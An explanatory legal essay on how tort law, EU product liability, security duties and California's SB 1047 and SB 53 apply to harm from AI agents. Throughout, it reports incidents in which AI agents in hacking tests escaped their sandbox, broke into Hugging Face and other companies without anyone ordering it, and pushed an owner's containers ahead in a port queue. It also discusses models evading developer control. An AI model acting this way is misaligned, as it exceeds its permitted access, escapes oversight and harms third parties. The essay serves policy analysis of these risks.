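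The best argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. In a negligence case, the victim has to point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under strict liability, the developer pays damages even if nobody can name one. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents if companies have no way, such as insurance, to manage their exposure.

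### Paying for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer from risking millions of deaths, because after such a disaster the developer would be bankrupt or no court would be functioning. He would make developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could easily have led to disaster, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly. He would also apply strict liability to advanced AI and require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with the danger.

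Suppose that in any year a developer's work has a 1% chance of causing an ordinary accident costing $1 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million a year, which the developer would never actually pay. To make it bear that cost through the ordinary accidents, a court would have to add punitive damages of

(0.000001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

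to the $1 million in compensation for each accident. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, provided that it could pay $101 million.

American courts could not easily make such awards today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), although the defendant in that case had acted in bad faith. The Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, and the main opinion considered the harm that the defendant's scheme might have caused.

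Estimating the probability of the catastrophe is a more serious difficulty. If one expert witness puts it at one in a million and another at one in a billion, the punitive damages would be $100 million by the first estimate and $100,000 by the second, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them. Large awards might also lead developers to hide their accidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public what its agents had done, but it might have hesitated if disclosure could have cost it $100 million.

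Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that ran hacking tests without monitors. However, insurers have little experience for pricing the risk. Weil's scheme as a whole is best suited to disasters that experts can describe but that have not happened yet. Punitive damages can't be calculated for a catastrophe nobody has imagined, but his proposed strict liability would still give developers a reason to look for such dangers.

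### California's ban on blaming the machine

A developer might also argue that its carelessness did not legally cause the harm because the AI agent's own decisions intervened. California barred this argument with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The new section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's analysis describes the bill as largely preemptive, because no court had yet tested the defence.

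TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would remove important arguments about foreseeability and user error, and could amount to strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The final text largely addresses this objection, because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and others' share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

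The ban may even be too narrow to make much difference in a case about an unforeseen attack. A developer cannot argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act as it did, and much of the same evidence would support both arguments. The section most helps a victim who can already prove carelessness, as the pedestrian in the legislature's example could.

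Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one.

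The words "causes to be accessed" fit OpenAI's role better than the federal statute's wording does. But Assembly Bill 316 only removes a defense, so LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The section added by the bill also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the company that suffered the break-in was Hugging Face, not LASST.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and the new text expressly counts software as a product. Each member state must write the rules into its own law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the start date, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

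Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its ability to learn after release and any cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. The directive also removes several obstacles that claimants face in negligence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely, although the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A family whose photographs disappear when criminals exploit a flaw in a home storage device could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer.

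The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer whose AI agent wastes their money cannot recover it this way, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This defence would protect the developers of most models under test, although a developer that used its own model commercially inside the EU might have put it into service.

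European politicians are arguing about whether to fill such gaps. The 2026 incidents renewed calls for a law on AI liability, including for harm during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The European Commission had already withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. Members of the European Parliament are split over reviving the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

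The directive's most important provision for unforeseen attacks is a defence that frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, a victim of an undiscoverable flaw gets no compensation, even though liability is otherwise strict.

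Courts have read the defence narrowly. In a 1997 case on similar words in the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that they refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer or its industry knew. An English court restricted the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which concerned patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection but for part of the period had no test to identify it. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could tell which bags were infected.

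An AI developer would face the same problem if it argued that nobody could have predicted a particular break-in. The industry has known since July 2026 that agents sometimes attack outside systems, so to use the defence, the developer would need to show that its model had a different and previously unknown kind of defect. A court that rejected the English reasoning might be more generous to the developer.

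Makers of ordinary software have a better chance of using the defence when an attacker exploits an unknown flaw, but that chance is shrinking. Objective knowledge includes what the best available methods can find, and AI models can now find serious flaws that human experts missed for years. Under the directive, this knowledge is also assessed for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including through updates. A company that releases a program in early 2027 with a flaw nobody could then have found might escape liability for an attack soon afterwards. It might still be liable for an attack in 2028 if a new model could quickly have found the flaw by then.

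## Do open-ended security duties cover attacks that no rulebook lists?

Product liability falls mainly on the companies that make software. Other laws require the organisations that use it, such as hotels, hospitals and ports, to protect their systems before anyone attacks. A legislature can write this duty as a rule that lists precautions, or as a standard that requires "reasonable" or "appropriate" security. Legislators can't list a precaution designed for an attack they haven't imagined. A standard may cover that attack, but it leaves organisations to work out what they have to do.

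### When is a rule worth writing?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between the two as a matter of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires once, before people act, while judges and lawyers must work out what a standard requires in each dispute. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often similar cases arise.

Suppose that researching and writing a rule against one kind of attack costs $2 million. Applying it costs $1,000 a case, because the only question is whether the company took the listed precaution. A standard costs $200,000 to write, but each case needs $51,000 of expert evidence and legal argument. The rule pays for itself after

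($2,000,000 − $200,000) ÷ ($51,000 − $1,000) = 36 cases

| | Total cost with rules | Total cost with one standard |
|---|---|---|
| A common attack, 500 cases | $2.5 million | $25.7 million |
| A rare attack, 3 cases | $2.0 million | $0.35 million |
| 100 possible attacks, of which 5 happen, 3 cases each | $200 million | $0.97 million |

The last row comes closest to the problem of novel attacks. The legislature has to write 100 rules because it doesn't know which five it will need. Even this example understates the weakness of rules, because it assumes somebody could list all 100 attacks in advance.

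These invented figures leave out what companies spend on legal advice. If 10,000 companies each pay $1,000 for advice on the meaning of "reasonable", the standard costs another $10 million. That would make it more expensive than a single rule for the rare attack, though still far cheaper than 100 rules. Companies need less advice as courts decide more cases, because precedents gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, but a company facing a new kind of attack has few precedents to consult.

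### Who should fill the gaps?

*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) calls a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every harmful action. No real law does this. A list of forbidden practices leaves out some harmful ones, and a ban on "unreasonable" practices has unclear boundaries. Laws about fast-changing technology tend to be especially incomplete. Somebody must therefore have the power to interpret the law and extend it to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power.

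Courts can hold this power, but they act only when someone brings them a case. Judges who started cases themselves would look less impartial. Regulators can investigate on their own initiative and stop a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone. Pistor and Xu point out that models of deterrence like Becker's assume a complete law, under which people can tell what the state will punish. When people cannot tell, a harsher punishment may do little to deter them.

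Pistor and Xu prefer regulators to courts when the law is highly incomplete, the harmful conduct is of a kind that a regulator can standardise, and letting it continue could substantially harm outsiders. Otherwise they prefer courts. Cybersecurity clearly meets the condition about harm to outsiders. In the port case, where an AI agent pushed its owner's containers to the front of the queue, the people whose medicines spoiled had no say in how the booking software was protected.

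Cybersecurity less clearly meets the condition about standardising. Attack methods vary too much for a regulator to describe them all in advance, but weaknesses in protection, such as shared passwords, unwatched networks and missing backups, are much more uniform across companies. A regulator can therefore set out much of what companies should do to protect themselves without predicting how they will be attacked.

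The evidence for the theory comes from financial markets in England, the United States and Germany. In all three countries, regulators with power to both make and enforce law emerged after courts had proved ineffective. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only one industry, and stock market fraud changes more slowly than hacking.

### Regulating how a company plans

A regulator still needs something to check. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three options. A regulator can prescribe equipment or methods, which works best when companies are similar and their technology is stable. It can set a target for results, such as an emissions limit, if it can measure those results cheaply. Or it can require companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them, which is management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer think the argument for this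 third option is strongest where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure.

Security fits that description well. A hospital and a port run different systems and replace them at different times. Results are hard to measure because a year without a known break-in may reflect good protection, good luck or an intruder nobody has noticed. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic called.

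Coglianese and Lazer's best example is meat. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff", but microbes are hard to detect that way. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have had to follow a different procedure:

1. Draw a flow chart of production and identify the hazards at each stage.
2. Find the points where the plant can control a hazard, and set a limit for each one.
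3. Check those points regularly and keep records.
4. When a reading exceeds its limit, find the cause and remove it.

The plant chooses the limits itself, and inspectors can review its plan and records and take their own samples. A port could do much the same with its computers by mapping its systems, working out how an intruder might move between them, deciding which events should raise an alarm, and testing whether they do.

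This approach is especially useful against unforeseen attacks because it forces companies to look for dangers they would otherwise have no reason to study. But a company may write a plan and never follow it. A Massachusetts law, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but does not require them to carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer accept that companies will probably not spend much on public goals unless the regulator can make sure they act on their plans.

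### Is old law enough?

Dickinson agrees that standards handle change better than rules, and he counts the Federal Trade Commission Act among the general laws he admires. He objects to statutes written for one technology. When elevators were new, American courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to them. Legislatures then added detailed laws about rope strength, brakes and operators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

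Dickinson argues that such laws go wrong because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies revise rules so slowly that the rules stay in force after the things they describe are gone. He would let innovation go ahead by default and have courts respond when it does harm. Pistor and Xu acknowledge that their model ignores industry's influence on regulators, which is one of Dickinson's objections. They answer that abolishing regulators would not fix the weak enforcement that led countries to create them.

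Dickinson also argues that the common law already has tools for accidents that nobody can fully explain. One is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify the exact software fault. But the doctrine depends on experience of similar accidents, so it would help the victim of a familiar failure inside an opaque system more than the victim of an unprecedented attack.

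The main objection to relying on courts is that they act after the harm, slowly, and only if someone sues. The Wyndham hotel case began with a break-in in April 2008 and ended with a settlement in December 2015. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Pistor and Xu (2003) warn in a companion paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, that court enforcement may fail to deter when the law is incomplete.

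Legislation is not necessarily faster. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, in September 2022, and its main duties do not apply until December 2027. A regulator's advantage is that it can act before the harm and without a claimant. Dickinson's sequence, in which the harm comes before the legal response, is reasonable when the first harm is small enough to learn from, as it was at Hugging Face, but it would be a poor way to deal with a first attack that closed a country's hospitals.

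### "Reasonable security" in the United States

Congress chose not to list unfair practices when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. A Senate committee had considered defining them, but concluded that if it wrote twenty into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". In the Wyndham case, the Third Circuit quoted this passage to show that Congress meant the term to develop over time. By August 2015, the FTC had used the term to bring more than fifty cases over weak cybersecurity, according to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015).

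The commission's allegations against Wyndham concerned basic security failures, not sophisticated attacks. At least one hotel used "micros", the name of a system's developer, as both the user name and password for that system. Hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and one connected to Wyndham's network with an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. In the first attack, the hackers guessed user names and passwords until they got into an administrator's account. In the second, they had access for about two months before customers complained of fraudulent charges. The three attacks exposed card details from more than 619,000 customers and led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

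The court read the statute as requiring a cost-benefit test. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a company has to weigh spending on stronger security against the probability and likely size of harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. The judges thought Wyndham had little basis for claiming surprise, especially after the second attack.

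The court also relied on a guidebook the commission published in 2007, which recommended measures such as encryption and firewalls but did not require any particular one. Dickinson dislikes this approach because agencies that use informal guidance avoid the public procedures for making rules. He has a point, since a company that ignored the guidebook broke no rule, yet the court used the guidebook as evidence of what the company should have known. But the guidebook was public and much easier to update than a regulation.

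Wyndham's attackers used old methods, so the decision does not directly establish what a company owes its customers when an intruder uses an unknown flaw. But the cost-benefit test suggests that a company could breach its duty even if nobody could have foreseen the method of attack, provided that the missing precaution was worth its cost as protection against intrusions in general. Some of the precautions Wyndham had neglected would also limit the damage from a new kind of attack. Encryption can protect stored card numbers however the intruder got in, and barriers between hotels' networks can keep a break-in at one hotel from spreading to thirty-nine.

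Three years later, the commission lost a case about how to enforce the duty. An employee at LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. The commission ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. The required elements included a risk assessment, safeguards against the risks it found, oversight of suppliers, and adjustments after testing, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order, Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this was management-based regulation.

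The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, cancelled the order in June 2018. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but found the order unenforceable because it did not tell the company to stop any specific act. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court as saying that the order required a complete overhaul of the security programme but contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

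The court considered how the commission would enforce the order if LabMD disobeyed. The commission would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation (Washington Legal Foundation, 2018). Suppose its expert testified that reasonable security required a certain kind of monitoring, and LabMD's expert disagreed. A judge with only the word "reasonable" to apply could hardly find the evidence of a violation clear and convincing.

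The two decisions are compatible because a court can use a standard to judge what a company has already done, as in *Wyndham*, but an order that threatens punishment for future conduct must be more precise. The commission has since written more detailed orders, which typically name measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. These orders are easier to enforce than the LabMD order but more likely to go out of date.

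### Security duties in the European Union

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to provide security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data and the harm a breach could do. It lists encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing only as examples of measures to use where appropriate.

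The EU's Court of Justice explained this duty in case C-340/21, decided in December 2023. Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency and published the data of more than six million people online. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared somebody would misuse her data or blackmail her. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. But the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage. The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm.

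This is better for victims than American negligence law, where the claimant usually has to prove carelessness. If the bookings in the port case contained lorry drivers' names and telephone numbers, a driver could sue a European port whose security had failed. The port could show that nobody had known about the flaw in the login page, but it would probably also have to explain why one login gave access to every booking and why nothing raised an alarm as the agent read them.

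The NIS2 Directive of 2022 protects services as well as data. It covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, including those that manage ports. Article 21 requires proportionate measures based on an "all-hazards approach", and the directive's introduction gives theft, fire, flood and power failure as examples of hazards. An "incident" is any event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone intended it. A port's duty to protect against an AI agent therefore applies even though the agent lacks a guilty mind, which causes so much trouble in criminal law.

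NIS2 combines this standard with a list of ten areas that every organisation must address, including backups, staff training, supplier security, and stronger login checks where appropriate. Senior managers must approve and oversee the measures, and can be liable if the organisation fails in its duty. Requiring their approval is a sensible safeguard against plans that exist only on paper, because senior managers control budgets.

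The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to assess the risks, ship products in a secure configuration, limit the ways attackers can get in and reduce the effects of a break-in. They must also test their products regularly and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A product must have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when it goes on sale. A product with an unknown flaw can still meet that requirement, but a manufacturer that never looked for flaws would breach the duty to test.

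| Law | Who has the duty in the port case | What it protects | Highest fine for breaking the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Ports, for drivers' personal data | People whose data an organisation holds | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Ports, for their systems and services | Important services | At least €10 million or 2% for "essential" organisations |
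| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the booking software, if it sold the software as a product after the duties began | Users of digital products | €15 million or 2.5% |

The higher of the two amounts applies in each case. Each member state sets its own maximum under NIS2, and the table gives the lowest maximum the directive allows.

### What is reasonable against an attacker that works at machine speed?

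All three European laws can apply to an attack by a new method or a new kind of attacker. Speed is harder to deal with, because it changes which precautions work.

Suppose that a company's security staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and that an intrusion begins at a random moment. If it lasts three hours, like one of the AI-assisted attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report, the chance that it overlaps with a shift is

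5 × (8 + 3) ÷ 168 ≈ 33%

An intrusion that lasts 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the test network Zero Energy, has about a 70% chance of overlapping with office hours. An intruder who stays for two months, like Wyndham's, will certainly be there during office hours. Monitoring only during those hours may have been reasonable for a medium-sized company when most intruders stayed for weeks. If attacks last three hours, it will miss two-thirds of them even if the staff never make a mistake.

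The obvious remedy is software that cuts off a suspicious account without waiting for a person, but a false alarm at a hospital might lock a doctor out of a patient's records. Such errors have to count as part of the burden in the cost-benefit test. A court might reasonably expect a bank to use automatic blocking everywhere and a hospital to use it only where a mistake would not endanger patients.

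"State of the art" sets a higher standard than "reasonable", though EU law does not define it precisely. In a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of technical demand. The lowest requires methods that most practitioners already accept, so it lags behind new developments. The state of the art requires the best methods in technical development, whether or not most practitioners have adopted them. The highest follows the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet put it into practice. On this reading, a European company cannot defend poor monitoring by showing that its competitors' monitoring is equally poor. But the GDPR and NIS2 also take cost into account, so a small company need not buy everything that a bank would.

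AI may soon change what counts as the state of the art in testing. If a company can have a model attack its own network for a few hundred dollars, as AISI did with Zero Energy, it will struggle to argue that looking for the weakness would have cost too much. Beyond the price of the run, the company needs access to a model that will carry out attacks, a safe way to run it, and people to fix what it finds. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

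Open-ended security duties also raise the question of how quickly companies must update their defences as new attack capabilities are reported. OpenAI's models became considerably better at hacking within five months of the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that reviews its defences once a year could be diligent and still be prepared only for less capable attackers. A judge should ask what the company could have learned before the attack and how much time it had to act, because a company can't be expected to respond to a new result within a day of publication.

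### Technical standards and safe harbours

Many companies would rather follow a checklist than argue about whether their security was reasonable. Technical standards meet part of this demand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) both publish several on cybersecurity. These standards are usually voluntary, but a law can reward companies for following them.

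Ohio passed the best-known law of this kind in 2018. Under it, a company sued for failing to prevent a data breach through reasonable security has a defence if it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to one of the technical standards listed in the law. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. How much a company must do depends on its size, resources and the sensitivity of its data. Utah and Iowa have similar laws, while Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

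European laws vary in how much protection they give companies that follow a recognised code or standard. Following an approved code of conduct can help to show compliance with Article 32 of the GDPR, but does not settle the matter. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that follows an officially recognised European technical standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The FTC's settlement with Wyndham also included a safe harbour, which treated the company as complying with the main security requirement if an independent assessor certified that it met the payment card industry's technical standard or an approved alternative.

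A safe harbour addresses the weakness Kaplow finds in standards, since a company no longer has to guess what a judge will think. It also gives companies a reason to spend money on security before an attack, but they may do no more than the checklist requires.

Bad security advice can last for years, as password rules show. In 2003 NIST guidance encouraged complicated passwords that users changed regularly. People responded by making small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. In 2017 NIST reversed course and told organisations not to force changes without evidence that someone had stolen the password. But the payment card industry's technical standard went on requiring a change every ninety days until 2024, so for seven years a company that followed NIST's latest advice could fail a card-security audit. The standard's successor still requires the change for some accounts that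 have no other protection.

Deadlines for installing updates could become a more serious example. Version 4.0 of the card standard allows a month to install fixes for critical flaws, and the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme allows fourteen days. These periods made sense when a skilled person needed a lot of work to turn a published fix into an attack. Lee's Firefox experiment showed that a freely downloadable model can now do it cheaply. A company could meet either deadline and still be exposed for most of the period when an attack is most likely.

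Ohio's law allows for change, but slowly. The publisher of a technical standard needs time to write a revision, and companies then have a year to adapt to it. At the pace AISI has measured, AI models will be far better at hacking by the end of that year.

How much a safe harbour discourages companies from improving their security depends on what the technical standard contains. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework mostly describes goals, such as watching networks for harmful events, and companies choose their own tools, so they can adopt better ones each year and still meet the goals. A rule that fixes how often passwords must change or how soon updates must be installed becomes outdated much faster. A legislature could also deny the safe harbour to a company that knew the standard no longer protected against a serious threat. That would bring back some legal uncertainty, but only for companies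 that had received a warning.

Ohio's defence is also limited to breaches of personal information, so it would not protect a port from the owners of the spoiled medicines, whose claim concerns a disrupted queue.

### Do these duties reduce break-ins?

The evidence on whether security duties reduce attacks is thin. Researchers cannot observe attacks that never happened, many victims do not notice break-ins, and stricter laws can raise the recorded number because companies look harder. Companies also differ in ways unrelated to the law. The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but organisations that seek a security certificate were probably more careful to begin with.

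In a 2014 study of more than 2,000 American health care organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that those that invested in security before an incident later had fewer security failures than those that invested only after one. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the investment, which is consistent with some organisations buying only what they needed to comply.

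The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied encryption in hospitals in 2011. Many state laws excused organisations from telling patients about a breach if the lost data were encrypted, which gave hospitals a legal reason to use encryption. Miller and Tucker found that publicised data losses did not fall where hospitals used it, and that losses from stolen or missing equipment and from dishonest staff rose. Staff may have become less careful once they thought the data were safe. The study measured incidents rather than harm, and a thief may get little from an encrypted laptop, so encryption could still have protected patients.

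Management-based regulation has somewhat better results outside cybersecurity. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared more than 31,000 American manufacturing plants and found that those in states with laws requiring them to plan how to reduce pollution, such as Massachusetts, had cut their toxic releases more than plants in other states. Security plans may work less well because attackers, unlike pollution, adapt to get around them.

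None of these studies tested whether a legal duty reduces novel attacks, and such a study would be hard to design. The best argument for open-ended duties is therefore that backups, encryption, internal barriers and monitoring do not depend on knowing the attacker's method. A law that gets more companies to use them should reduce the harm from some unforeseen attacks, although nobody has measured by how much.

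### Could the FTC act against the developer?

All these duties fall on organisations that might be attacked or on the makers of their software. In the Hugging Face case, the question would be whether the victim had protected itself properly. Under one proposal, the FTC would apply the same long-standing wording to the developer of the attacking AI, treating an intrusion that no human ordered as an unfair practice by that developer.

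The proposal has an important advantage over hacking law, because the commission does not have to prove intent. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is also a helpful precedent. Neovi's website, Qchex, let anyone create and send cheques. The company did little to verify that users owned the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's accounts. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm, but the Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had caused it too, by running a system that it had reason to believe people were using for fraud. A developer that restarts a hacking test after its agents have escaped is in a similar position, but has a weaker defence because it has no criminal customer to blame.

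Other parts of the statutory test would be harder to meet, because the injury must be substantial and must fall on consumers. Hugging Face is a company, but the commission has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, and many individuals use the platform. The agents opened only five customer datasets, so the commission would probably have to argue that the tests were *likely* to cause substantial injury, which the statute also allows. The attack by Claude Opus 4.7 may be a stronger case if the user data it took belonged to individuals.

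Consumers could not have avoided either intrusion, so the remaining issue is whether the benefits of the tests outweighed the harm. Measuring how well a model can hack has value for public safety, but leaving the monitors off has much less, so the commission would do best to define the unfair practice as running such tests without monitoring or proper isolation. It could not declare every intrusion that nobody ordered unfair, because Congress requires it to weigh the benefits. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

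If the commission won, *LabMD* would require its order to be specific. An order to "develop AI safely" would fail, as the order to the laboratory did. An order not to run hacking tests on an internet-connected network unless someone is monitoring the agents would probably be specific enough. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent a developer from repeating an intrusion than to punish the first one.

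Federal enforcement also depends on the FTC being willing to bring the case. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, in response to the Trump administration's plan to remove burdens on AI. States can act without the FTC because most have their own laws against unfair practices, and many of these laws allow fines for a first violation. California's suit against OpenAI already asks for civil penalties.

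## What must AI developers do about dangers not yet identified?

Legislatures have also written laws for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These laws do not depend on how a court interprets a word such as "unfair", but their drafters still had to describe disasters that had never happened. Some require reasonable care, and some require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union's law also calls for companies to search for new risks.

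### A duty of care that never took effect

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill named harms including mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and similarly destructive crimes by an AI with limited human oversight. It also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

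That last category would have covered dangers the legislature had not thought of. For example, thousands of AI agents trading electricity could each obey the market's rules but together cause a long blackout during a heatwave. Nobody would have hacked anything or committed a crime, but the harm could be grave enough to count. The developer would still have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and so not for a danger that no careful company could have found.

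Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

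### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a "frontier model" but drops the cost test. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from using its own models internally.

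SB 1047 would have let a court ask whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, while under SB 53 the court asks whether the developer published a framework on the required subjects and did what the framework promised. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but the findings create no duty. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence.

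Suppose one developer's framework promises that a person will watch every hacking test and stop it at the first escape, while a competitor's promises "appropriate oversight". If both run the same test with nobody watching, only the first has clearly violated SB 53. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, which are hard to enforce, as the FTC found with its order against LabMD.

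### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

The frameworks have to deal with "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will contribute materially to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and the model must do at least one of the following:

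- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item addresses a recurring problem in the criminal cases, that an AI agent has no guilty mind. In effect, it writes into law Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", but it leaves unclear how far to take the comparison. Murder and theft depend on what the offender intended, so a court would have to decide whether to compare only the outward acts or also to treat the goals in an agent's written reasoning as the imagined human's intentions. Cyberattacks avoid this difficulty because the text covers them whether or not they would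 be crimes, though it doesn't define "cyberattack".

The list has gaps. The electricity traders committed no listed crime and did not evade anyone's control, so the list does not cover the blackout they caused, no matter how many people die. An agent that attacks a company while a person watches and fails to intervene may also fall outside the second item, although the agent might count as having evaded control.

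The thresholds are far above the harm done to Hugging Face, but they apply to potential harm, so a small incident can be evidence of a catastrophic risk. A developer that has seen its agents take over an internal server and reach the internet has evidence about their ability to evade control, even if nobody lost money. SB 53 also counts intangible property, so damage to data may count.

Courts could disagree about what counts as a "single incident." If the agent in the port case did $30 million of damage at each of forty ports, the total would be $1.2 billion, but this would meet the threshold only if a court treated the night as one incident rather than forty.

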